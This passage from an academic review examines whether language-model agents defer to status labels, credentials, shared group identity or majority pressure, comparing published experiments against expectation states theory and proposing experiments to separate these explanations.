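A more basic problem with the claim about status generalization is that the experiment never tested an irrelevant characteristic on its own. A team leader's rank may have nothing to do with film reviews, but each agent's prompt combined rank with relevant expertise, so the results cannot show whether rank alone would have had an effect.

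The number of trials per condition is also inconsistent, at 50 in the methods chapter and 497 to 499 in the results table. The larger number fits the results. For example, 24.1% is 120 out of 498, but no whole number out of 50 gives that percentage. With that many trials, the main gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, whatever their explanation.

### How much the pilot can show

The pilot is the main evidence that credentials alone have little effect, but it is too imprecise to support that conclusion. A p-value of .23 for a gap of 6 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. A true gap of 12 points would fit the result as well as a gap of zero. Rank alone also produced a 6-point gap among the sergeants, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance either, so the pilot does not show that the models were less sensitive to status than people.

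The rewritten prompts also introduced job titles, leadership and a statement about precedence, so the comparison cannot show which of these produced the larger gap.

A larger experiment has since tested a label given without an instruction. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence. After answering, a model learned that another assistant disagreed. One version described it only as "another assistant", and the other described it as specialised in the field. Neither version gave a reason for the disagreement or said whose answer should prevail.

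The specialist label made GPT-4o-mini change its answer 6.9 points more often. The increase was 5.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.0 for Mistral 7B and 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, while Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer 1.9 points less often. Without the legal questions, the label made Claude change its answer less often too.

Tang and Lin had added filler text to the prompts in this test to make their lengths similar, so the prompts also differed in how much filler they contained. In a version without filler, both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, and only their descriptions differed. The specialist label in this version added 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, it added 2.0 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.3.

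These effects are hard to explain as obedience, because the models were not told whom to follow. They are about as large as the gap in Barkett's pilot and the gaps that Vijjini and colleagues found between ranks in free conversation. The experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment had a much larger effect, also without an instruction to defer. An explicit order may well account for much of Barkett's 35-point gap, but models do respond to labels without one. However, all these experts were supposed to know about the question, so the results do not show that models generalize from irrelevant status.

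### Titles that change little

Some experiments in which a title had little effect are easier to reconcile with Barkett's view. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), one randomly chosen agent in each group was the "instructor", the others were "students", and all of them knew who the instructor was. The researchers looked at who got to speak, whose answers the group adopted and whether correct initial information survived the discussion. The instructor did not simply dominate, and when the instructor had correct information, the title did not help it prevail. A title that implies both knowledge and authority can therefore fail to produce the order that the theory predicts for people.

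*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) separates the effect of titles from the effect of rules. Its agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much. One agent, the "king", moves last, can see everything and has no limit on what it takes, while the others are "peasants". The researchers replaced these titles with neutral names but kept the rules. With GPT-4o-mini, the resource still collapsed in all five runs, usually within about one round, and the former king took 98.3% of what the agents extracted. With GPT-4o, the resource still lasted all 12 rounds in every run, and the former king took 30.0%.

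In this experiment, the agents' powers evidently mattered more than their titles. But the experiment was about control over a resource, which is power in the sense used earlier, and the agents were not looking for a correct answer together. It supports the general idea that models respond to the rules of a situation, but provides little evidence about whose judgment they trust.

Other evidence weakens the explanation that models defer because they tend to follow rules in general. Developers usually intend a model to follow its system prompt over a user's message when the two conflict. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, builds on findings that models often break this rule but strongly obey social cues, such as a claim to authority or a reported consensus. If models deferred only because they follow official instructions, the official ranking of instructions should affect them at least as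 much as these cues do.

Zeng also found that conflicts between system and user instructions produced different patterns of activity inside the models from conflicts involving social cues, which suggests that models treat the two differently. But when Zeng strengthened the patterns derived from social cues, the models became more likely to follow instructions, whoever had given them. Responses to authority may therefore be partly connected to ordinary instruction-following.

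### What the sergeants were told

A defender of expectation states theory could object that people in the original experiment followed instructions too. Berger and colleagues repeatedly told the sergeants that using a partner's advice was legitimate and necessary, and that making a correct final choice was what mattered. These instructions create the collective orientation that the theory requires, and some other experiments in the same setting scored the two participants as a team to create it. Barkett's reminder before the final rating serves the same purpose, so it would be unfair to dismiss the models' deference merely because a prompt encouraged them to listen.

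This is a good reply with regard to the reminder. Both agents received the reminder in every condition, including those with equal status. It can therefore help explain why the agents yielded so often, but not why the junior yielded more than the senior.

It does not work for the statement about precedence. The experimenters told the human participants to consider each other's answers, but not whom to follow. Even when they told some sergeants that people with higher test scores did better at the task, they let the sergeants decide how to use that information. Barkett's prompts also specified whom the agents should follow. A trainee agent that accepts a senior's rating under those conditions may be treating the senior as a better judge of reviews, or may just be following instructions.

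To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the label and the order independently. One group of agents could be told only that their partner is an experienced critic. A second could be told only that their partner's rating takes precedence, with no mention of rank or credentials. A third could pair experienced critics with trainees and tell both that the trainee's rating takes precedence. If models only follow instructions about rank, the label should have no effect in the first group, and the third group should follow the order as closely as the second. If models also form expectations of competence, the critic should have extra influence in the first group and lose some, but not all, of it in the third.

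Replacing the critic with a surgeon and the trainee with a hospital porter would then test status generalization, since neither occupation is known to be relevant to judging film reviews.

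## Whether influence passes through expected competence

The three interpretations differ first on what happens between a model reading a label and changing its answer. According to expectation states theory, the label changes expected competence, which then changes the answer. A model that merely follows instructions about rank needs no such step. Li and colleagues' finding that partners trusted "White" personas least would fit the theory only if the models also expected less competence from those personas.

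The most direct way to test whether a persona's influence passes through expected competence is to ask for competence ratings. Before any exchange, researchers could ask a model how many of the next 100 questions it and its partner will each answer correctly. Suppose the label "surgeon" raises the partner's expected score by 10 points compared with "porter", and that, among partners with the same label, each extra expected point raises deference by 0.4 percentage points. Expected competence then accounts for 10 × 0.4 = 4 percentage points of the label's effect on deference. If the whole effect is 6 percentage points, the other 2 must have another source, such as a habit of agreeing with doctors.

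This calculation can mislead, because a general preference for prestigious words could raise both the ratings and the deference. A stronger test is to change the agent's expectation while keeping its partner's label the same. Researchers can tell the agent how well its partner has done in the past, or find the internal activity that represents the partner's competence and alter it. If influence passes through expected competence, either change should alter the agent's answer.

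Expectations of competence are also relative, so a status difference should make the higher-status member resist more and the lower-status member yield more. An effect on only one of them is weaker evidence that influence passes through expected competence. In Barkett's experiment, for example, the high-status framing mainly made the model that received it more resistant.

### A professor with a poor record

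Batra and colleagues compared a credential with a record of past performance. They gave each of three small open-weight models a question, its own earlier argument for one answer, and a peer's argument for another. A short description introduced the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". Besides these six combinations, a seventh version had no description. They also varied whether the peer's argument was strong or weak.

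They measured how far the model favoured the peer's answer, Y, over its own earlier answer, X, just before it replied:

*m* = log *p*(Y) − log *p*(X)

An increase of 0.69 in *m* doubles the odds of Y against X. To isolate each cue, the researchers ran the same question with two different descriptions. They copied the model's internal state at the last layer, just before it answered, from one run into the other.

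| Model | Professor instead of member of the public | Strong record instead of poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.077 (odds × 1.08) | +0.560 (odds × 1.75) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.011 (odds × 1.01) | +0.876 (odds × 2.40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.793 (odds × 2.21) | +1.905 (odds × 6.72) |

The track record outweighed the credential in every model, though the credential's effect varied about seventyfold between models. The comparison somewhat favours the record, because calling a peer's record "poor" says that the peer has failed before, while calling the peer "an ordinary member of the public" doesn't say that they are incompetent. The theory also predicts that the record will matter more, because past success at the task is more directly relevant to it than a title is.

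All three models trusted a professor with a poor record less than a peer with no description, by 0.20 on Qwen and by almost 1 on Llama and Gemma. Among peers with poor records, being a professor reduced influence on Llama (−0.383) and Gemma (−0.097) and made no detectable difference on Qwen (+0.010).

The Qwen result fits poorly with the standard version of the theory, in which people combine contrary information. In the earlier example of the captain and the sergeant, the sergeant's lower rank still reduced his lead by a quarter when he was better at the task. A professorship should likewise have partly offset a poor record. The result fits better with the narrower proposal that people use status only when they know nothing about performance. It also fits an agent that treats a title as a rough guide to accuracy and drops it once it has better evidence.

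### What the internal states can show

Very little computation remains at the last layer, so the swap there does not show how a model arrived at its answer. It should have about the same effect as changing the description in the prompt. On Qwen, changing "member of the public" to "professor" in the prompt moved *m* by 0.11, while the swap moved it by 0.077.

In a more informative test, Batra and colleagues rescaled the two changes in internal state to the same size, since the record might have had the larger effect only because it changed the state more. The record's effect was still 3.7 times the credential's on Qwen, 14.3 times on Llama and 1.4 times on Gemma. If both cues only raised or lowered a single internal estimate of the peer's competence, changes of equal size should have had equal effects. Gemma's result is fairly close to this, but Llama's is not. However, part of each change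 may encode the wording of the description, which would make the ratios hard to interpret.

Batra and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to tell professors from members of the public on Qwen. It scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows at most that information about the distinction is still present in the model when it answers. That information could be just the word "professor", with no estimate of competence. Elsewhere in the paper, a tenth of the probes trained on shuffled labels still scored 0.932 or more at separating moral questions from factual ones at Qwen's best layer. Differences in topic made that task easier, but the result shows that 0.5 may be the wrong baseline.

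Other interventions traced how information about the peer travels through the model. When the researchers copied only the internal states at the words describing the track record, the result depended on the layer. At layer 12 of 32, the copy reproduced 24% of the record's effect on Qwen but only 3% on Llama, where the information had apparently already passed to later parts of the text. Blocking all attention links to the peers' messages removed their entire effect on Llama and Gemma and 80% of it on Qwen, which also has layers that carry information forward in another way. These results suggest where to look for an expectation of competence but do not identify one.

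Asking an agent why it changed its mind would not show whether expected competence caused the change either. In the group debates, Batra and colleagues stopped agents that had read their peers' messages but had not yet written any reasoning, and made them answer at once. Of the answers that agents went on to change, 65.4% on Qwen, 52.4% on Llama and 48.5% on Gemma had already changed by then. When agents reconsidered without seeing their peers' messages, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. An agent may therefore have decided to change its answer before it writes an explanation that cites a peer's expertise.

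### Specialists who disagree

In Tang and Lin's experiment, a source described as specialised usually made a model change its answer more often than an anonymous source did. The experiment also shows whether those changes were improvements. Let *a* be the share of a model's first answers that are correct, *h* the share of its correct answers that it abandons, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that it changes. On yes-or-no questions, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so revision changes accuracy by:

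(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

Revision raises accuracy only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of first answers that are correct, *b* is the probability of changing a wrong answer, and *h* is the probability of changing a correct one. GPT-4o-mini's first answers were 87.0% correct, so it needed to be 6.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. When a specialist disagreed, it was only 1.7 times as likely, and its accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points.

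| Model | Correct answers abandoned, anonymous → specialist | Wrong answers corrected, anonymous → specialist | Label's effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% → 16.9% | 21.6% → 28.2% | −5.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 15.5% | 57.7% → 62.0% | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.0% → 11.4% | 48.8% → 65.6% | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% → 23.3% | 16.1% → 26.1% | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% → 10.2% | 20.2% → 22.6% | +2.4 |

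A specialist's disagreement lowered accuracy in all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most, but the specialist label made almost no difference to its accuracy. When the source was anonymous, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and the label made it slightly more selective about which answers it abandoned. Among four newer models in a smaller test, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid a loss, and it changed just seven of 249 answers.

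Tang and Lin then varied how reliable the source sounded. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | Anonymous | Specialist who "may be wrong" | Specialist | Specialist with a good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.0% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.8% | 9.2% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
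| Grok-4.5 | 5.2% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |

The three specialist descriptions have the expected order in every model, as they should if the wording changes the model's estimate of the specialist's reliability. But saying that a specialist may be wrong adds little information, since any specialist may be, and yet for Claude Sonnet 4 the phrase made a specialist much less influential than an unknown assistant. The model may have read it as a hint to keep its own answer, which would be closer to following an instruction than to judging competence. The prompts in this test also contained different amounts of filler.

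A source that seems competent should also make a model more confident when the two agree. For GPT-5.6-terra, the specialist label raised the rate of revision by 6.8 points when the source disagreed and lowered it by 4.8 points when the source agreed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the changes were +8.0 and −10.2 points. Both models seem to have given specialists more weight in general. For GPT-4o-mini, the label had an effect only when the source disagreed, with changes of +4.4 and 0.0 points, which looks more like yielding to disagreement than responding to competence.

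Finally, Tang and Lin told models to revise only if the evidence passage supported the change. When the specialist gave an answer without reasons, three models together abandoned 76 correct answers with this instruction, compared with 171 without it. They also corrected 45 wrong answers, up from 39. The evidence was the same both times, so much of the specialist's harmful influence must have depended on the models not checking the evidence closely.

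The instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument. In a test without filler, it reduced the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 gave up correct answers from 24.7% to 20.2%. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 28.1% to 24.6%, which could be chance, and none of the other five models changed significantly.

### Beliefs that models may not act on

None of these experiments asked models how competent they thought the source was. Studies of bias do ask such questions, usually about groups of people, and often separate competence from warmth. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) describes warmth as a person's perceived intent and competence as the capability to act on that intent successfully. A model could therefore like a persona without expecting it to be right.

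Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, asked six recent models to rate people from China's 34 provincial-level regions on four traits related to competence and four related to warmth. The models then made decisions about education, jobs and social life by choosing between pairs of candidates who differed only in where they came from.

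On average, competence ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with a region's economic output, and choices for jobs had a correlation of 0.76. The ratings therefore resemble the status beliefs that the theory requires, and the choices follow a similar pattern. But a general preference for richer regions could produce both results, and the social choices suggest such a preference. Models rated people from regions with higher incomes as slightly less warm (−0.31) but strongly favored them in decisions about romance, cooperation and trust (0.72).

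GLM-5.2 shows that a model can also hold a belief without using it in a particular decision. Its competence ratings followed economic output as closely as the other models' ratings did (0.84), but its choices in education hardly did (0.17, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the others). Its ratings would therefore have been a poor predictor of whom it favoured for a university place.

Models also form impressions of the people they talk to. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found internal patterns in several open-weight chatbots that correspond to guesses about a user's gender, age, education and social class. The forum post *What gives you away* reports that such guesses form after a single message.

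Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, showed that similar patterns can affect what a model writes. When they strengthened or weakened the pattern for gender, the model's guesses about the user's first name changed accordingly. In their tests, GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. Yet when its stored notes mentioned sports associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male occupation 82.7% of the time, and less often when the notes mentioned sports associated with women.

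Informal tests from 2026 found the opposite combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated from remarks about boarding school or double shifts that one user earned at least $800,000 a year and another about $85,000. When the two users asked the same question about salary, it suggested about $147,500 and $145,000. Small cues about gender did, however, change recommendations for books and holidays. The tests used few prompts, but they suggest that models use such impressions selectively, perhaps because training discourages using them where that would look like discrimination.

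So demographic labels may suppress an ordinary status order that would return if the labels were less obvious. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) partly test this in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. They gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with one option that was better for the person described. The prompt either stated that person's gender and race or required the model to work them out from clues in a logic puzzle.

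Averaged over 13 models (one mostly failed to give usable answers), the puzzle made decisions turn against the person 4.4 points more often and in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. Mistaken identities do not explain the change, because nearly all the solutions the researchers could read were correct.

The study measures fair treatment rather than expected competence, but its averages can still show whether a hidden preference for men or White people emerged. The net figure is how often revealing a person's identity changed a decision in their favour, minus how often it changed one against them.

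| Net effect of revealing identity, in points | Stated | Worked out from puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Women | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Black people | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| White people | +2.8 | −0.1 |

All four groups lost about 3 to 4 points. Women were 2.3 points ahead of men when the prompt stated their identities and 1.8 points ahead when it did not, so there was no preference for men. The gap between White and Black people grew by only 0.4 points. Shafiei and colleagues found that the effort of solving a puzzle accounts for most of the change in the smaller open-weight models. The study shows that the form of a label matters, but gives little evidence that a conventional status order underlies this effect.

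### Status bias or sound inference

Even if a credential works by raising expected competence, that does not make the effect a bias. Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *a*, and a partner who makes independent errors does so with probability *r*. If they disagree, the probability that the agent is right is:

*a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*]

When the two disagree, the agent should switch to its partner's answer if the partner's accuracy, *r*, is greater than its own, *a*. Suppose *a* is 87%. If the partner is right 75% of the time, the agent's answer has a 69% chance of being correct, so the agent should keep it. If the partner is right 95% of the time, that chance falls to 26%. The agent should therefore switch if the label "specialist" raises a reasonable estimate of *r* from 75% to 95%.

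Tang and Lin acknowledge that an expert label can justify some deference. Their accuracy figures cannot show whether models deferred too much, because the specialist always gave the opposite of the model's first answer. With GPT-4o-mini, the specialist was therefore right only 13% of the time, and the model had no way to detect this. Even a rational agent could lose accuracy by trusting such a misleading source.

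A stronger objection is that the models had the relevant evidence in front of them. A specialist's bare assertion should count for less if the specialist has read only the same passage than if they have other information. The models made far fewer harmful changes after being told to check the passage, which suggests that they had been giving the assertion too much weight. Overestimating how much a competent source adds is a different mistake from believing without good reason that a high-status source is competent.

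Batra and colleagues' results suggest sound inference in one respect, because a title did not make up for a poor record. But models also gave the same text more weight when it was labelled as their own. Labelling a peer's response this way raised *m* by 0.75 to 1.30, more than the professor's title did in any of the three models. This is hard to justify as inference if the model has no reason to think itself more reliable than its peer. In the theory's terms, it resembles the general tendency to keep one's own choice (*m* in the formula for P(s)) rather than an effect of status.

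When copies of one model debate, a credential is also poor evidence of competence, because a designer chose which copy plays the expert. An agent with this information would have little reason to expect more from the "surgeon" than from the "porter". Agents usually lack it, so their deference may be a reasonable response to a false description.

### An experiment to separate them

Pairing a surgeon persona with a hospital porter persona on film reviews could also separate status bias from sound inference, provided that the labels cannot be evidence of ability. To make sure they aren't, the researchers would tell both agents that they are copies of one model and that a coin toss assigned their roles. Before the agents see each other's ratings, separate copies with the same prompts would estimate how accurate each agent will be, so that asking for the estimates doesn't influence the exchange.

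Some pairs would receive no information about past performance. Others would learn that the two agents had done equally well on many earlier reviews. The researchers would not tell the agents whose rating takes precedence, and would record how often each agent yields and how often it holds firm.

| If models... | Competence ratings | Influence, no record given | Influence, equal good records |
|---|---|---|---|
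| only follow instructions about rank | Need not predict influence | Equal | Equal |
| draw sound inferences | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| generalize from status | Higher for the surgeon | Greater for the surgeon | Still greater for the surgeon, but by less |

The second row depends on the coin toss. Without it, an agent might reasonably suspect that surgeons read more carefully, and only the equal records would distinguish that inference from an effect of status. Suppose the agent expects a surgeon to be right 75% of the time and a porter 65%, and gives each expectation the same weight as ten observed answers. After learning that both got 80 out of 100 right, it should expect 79.5% from the surgeon and 78.6% from the porter, which reduces the difference from 10 points to less than 1.

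Expectation states theory predicts a larger remaining effect of rank. With *q* at 0.10, the 1977 formulas give a gap in P(s) of about 9 percentage points for rank alone and about 5 when both people are known to be good at the task. The experiment would need enough trials to distinguish a 5-point gap from almost no gap.

The first two rows cannot be distinguished using the table alone, so a further condition would give the porter the better record. An agent that forms expectations should then follow the porter more often and rate the porter as more competent. An agent that responds only to orders should ignore the record, because nobody has told it to use that information.

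## Whether shared identity or majority pressure explains influence better

An agent may follow its partners because they share its persona or hold the majority view, and neither reason depends on rank.

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people favour their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. An offshoot, self-categorization theory, applies this idea to influence. It holds that people expect to agree with others like themselves, so they doubt their answer when members of their own group disagree with them, but not when outsiders do.

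Research on conformity instead emphasises how many people agree. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same, obviously wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer in about 32% of trials, but in only about 5.5% when one actor answered correctly.

*Group Membership and Social Influence* (Barnum and Markovsky, 2007) tested shared identity with the same kind of ambiguous rectangles that the sergeants judged. The researchers told each male student that he preferred Paul Klee's paintings to Wassily Kandinsky's, and that his partner preferred one or the other. Students kept their own answer in 56.1% of disagreements with a partner who preferred Klee and 63.3% of those with a partner who preferred Kandinsky, compared with 63.2% when the researchers mentioned no groups. The 7-point gap between the two kinds of partner is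 about as large as the one that rank alone produced among the sergeants, though it comes from only 65 students.

A taste for Klee is not a status characteristic, because the two groups don't agree on which taste is better. Yet students rated a fellow Klee admirer's task ability at 55 out of 100 and a Kandinsky admirer's at 46 (one-tailed p = .047). Shared identity may therefore also increase influence by raising expected competence. If so, competence ratings alone cannot distinguish between the two theories.

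Shared identity may affect whether expectation states theory applies. The theory's scope conditions require people to be willing to take each other's views into account, and Oldmeadow, Platow and Foddy (2005) found that people were more willing to do this when they saw their partner as a member of their own group.

### What each account predicts for a pair

Suppose two agents disagree, and each has either a higher-status or a lower-status persona. The table shows how often each account predicts an agent will yield, compared with an agent in a pair without personas.

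| | Partner has higher-status persona | Partner has lower-status persona |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has higher-status persona | Status: same. Identity: more. Numbers: same. | Status: less. Identity: less. Numbers: same. |
| Agent has lower-status persona | Status: more. Identity: less. Numbers: same. | Status: same. Identity: more. Numbers: same. |

Neither side can have a majority here because one agent always faces one other. Averaging the two cells in which the personas differ cancels out the effects of status. In the earlier example, the captain yielded in 30.4% of disagreements and the sergeant in 39.6%, for an average of 35%. The formula predicts the same rate for two captains or two sergeants, so if agents with the same persona yield more than this average, status cannot be the reason. The difference between the two mixed cells measures the effect of status.

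Li and colleagues report the average conformity rate for all pairs of personas and for pairs with the same persona. These figures come from single-round tests in which both agents had a persona.

| Conformity rate | Gender, all pairs | Gender, same persona | Race, all pairs | Race, same persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science questions | 85.9% | 86.3% | 84.6% | 86.5% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, science questions | 56.3% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
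| DeepSeek-V3, science questions | 54.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o, claims | 68.1% | 71.8% | 64.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, claims | 43.5% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, claims | 72.3% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |

Agents with the same persona conformed more than the average for all pairs in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was race on the science questions with Gemini. The averages for all pairs appear to include the same-persona pairs, which would understate the difference between same-persona and mixed pairs. For race on the claims with Gemini, the published rates are 33.7% for all pairs and 46.0% for same-race pairs, which would imply a rate of about 29.6% between agents of different races.

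Each persona appears equally often on both sides of the disagreement, so no fixed status order, conventional or reversed, could produce these gaps. Shared identity seems to matter on the claims, where the gap between the published averages is about 6 points. On the science questions the gap is only about 1 point, so expectation states theory does better on the task that fits its scope conditions. Self-categorization theory can explain the difference, because a group's views are a guide to what "people like me" should think about policing, but not about particle physics.

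Another of Li and colleagues' signs of favouritism is ambiguous. Over five rounds, White agents persuaded other White agents more often than they persuaded Black agents. Shared identity predicts this, but so does a reversed status order in which Black agents rank higher. A better test is whether Black agents persuade each other more often than they persuade White agents, which shared identity predicts but a reversed status order does not.

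### Arbitrary groups facing a unanimous majority

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, combined group labels with majority pressure. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions, from comparing the lengths of lines drawn in text to logic puzzles, and kept only the questions each model had answered correctly alone. The model then saw answers that the researchers had written and attributed to seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. Without group labels, models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials.

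| Groups | Majority from model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Seven participants opposed the model every time, so the size of the majority cannot explain why a model was four times as likely to follow its own colour group as the other. Status cannot explain it either, because swapping the colours changed the results by less than a point. The models mostly discounted the other group, whereas the students in Barnum and Markovsky's study trusted their own group more and treated the other group like strangers.

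When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%. On average, conformity to a majority from either group did not differ significantly from that rate, so the researchers conclude that reasoning suppresses most of the effect of identity. But the models still conformed more to their own group (8.1%) than to the other (5.6%, p = .001).

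### Majorities with a credential

Another experiment labeled participants as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", or as lacking that credential. When the model also had the credential, a credentialed majority raised conformity from 13.3% to 23.5%, about three times the average increase for a majority from the model's own group in the earlier tests. Sharing the credential explains part of this increase, since conformity was 19.6% when the prompt did not mention whether the model had the credential.

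A safety audit has no obvious bearing on a chemistry question, so this looks like status generalization. But a model might have good reason to distrust a system described as "unaligned", because that system could be giving wrong answers on purpose.

The experiment also provides figures for all four cells of a two-by-two table:

| | Majority has the credential | Majority lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
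| Model lacks it | 18.9% | 11.8% |

On average across the table, the majority's credential raised conformity by about 14 points, and having the same standing as the majority raised it by about 7. The model's own credential lowered it by only 2. This is a problem for expectation states theory, in which only the difference in standing between members matters. If that were right, the model's own credential would have lowered conformity about as much as the majority's raised it, and models without the credential would have yielded most to a majority that had it. Instead, models that shared the credential with the majority yielded more.

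### An ally who makes things worse

Soffer and colleagues then had one of the seven participants act as an ally by giving the correct answer. When the model and the majority had the credential, an ally who also had it did not significantly change conformity to the wrong answer (20.6%, compared with 23.5% without an ally). An ally who lacked it raised conformity to 35.8%.

This increase cannot be explained by a simple additive account of status, in which everyone's opinion counts and a high-status member's counts for more. If status worked that way, replacing one of seven high-status opponents with a low-status supporter should weaken the case for the wrong answer, at least slightly.

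The ally did not raise conformity when the majority lacked the credential. Among models without the credential, for example, the conformity rate was 11.8% without the ally and 11.4% with it. Assuming that low-status support counts against an answer therefore doesn't save the account, because the same ally should then have raised conformity here too.

The effect seems to depend on the contrast between the ally and the majority. A credential shared by all seven participants gives the model no reason to prefer one answer to another. If only the ally lacks it, the credential separates the two answers, and a model that has it may follow the participants who share its label. Other group labels, including arbitrary ones, had a similar but smaller effect. An ally from the other group raised conformity to the model's own group from 16.7% to 21.4% on average.

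However, matching labels do not fully explain influence. The ally without the credential also raised conformity among models that lacked the credential, from 18.9% to 23.8%. Social identity theory would predict lower conformity, because this ally belonged to the model's own group.

### Conformity, reconsideration and argument

When nobody had a label, one correct ally made little difference to average conformity (13.3% without an ally and 14.1% with one). Most small and medium-sized models gave up the wrong answer only when its supporters were close to being a minority. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity fell steadily from 7.1% with no allies to 0.2% with five. The number of allies clearly matters, but a single ally had much less effect on average than it did on Asch's participants.

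An agent can switch to the majority's answer without being influenced by the majority. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and selected those on which the copies disagreed. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer in each. It reconsidered alone, saw the other agents' answers, or saw both their answers and their reasoning.

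| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held firm alone, but adopted another agent's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Held firm in both of those conditions, but adopted another agent's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Showed some other pattern of change | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

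Hao and colleagues count only 960 cases as strict conformity, 29.3% of those in which the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. The agent corrected a mistake in 349 of them, gave up a correct answer in 295, and exchanged one wrong answer for another in 316. Li and colleagues did not check whether agents would have changed their answers alone, so their conformity rates probably overstate how much partners influenced each other. Their comparison between same-persona and other pairs is more reliable, provided that agents in both would change their answers alone about equally often.

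In another test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were correct. Agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. This 84-point range is far larger than the effect of any persona discussed so far. It may not all come from social pressure, because several agents reaching the same answer is also evidence that the answer is right. That evidence is weaker when the agents are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes.

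Arguments affect a peer's influence even when the number of peers stays the same. In a sample chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, a single peer gave a wrong answer either without an explanation or with a plausible but false one. The explanation raised adoption of the wrong answer from 64.4% to 87.0% with GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23.4% to 54.4% with Qwen3-Plus.

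### Group size without a visible majority

The size of a group can affect its decision even if no agent sees what the majority thinks. Flint, Aiello and colleagues show this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), using a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "man" or "woman", and earn points if they pick the same one. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. To study large populations, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities.

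Larger populations were more predictable. A single GPT-4o agent showed no clear preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

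The words in this game are options to choose, not personas, so a win for "African" does not mean agents with an African persona gained influence. The results do show why a bias measured in pairs may not hold in larger groups. In Li and colleagues' Gemini debates, Black agents' advantage in pairs reversed in larger groups on the science questions but grew on the claims. However, their agents saw everyone's answers, so the cause may be different.

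### Varying status, identity and numbers separately

Shared identity best explains how demographic personas debate contested claims, but it adds little when pairs answer science questions. When an agent can see the whole group's opinions, how they are split usually matters most, though labels can greatly strengthen or weaken a majority's influence. In large populations whose members interact only in pairs, group size can determine the outcome without either status or a visible majority.

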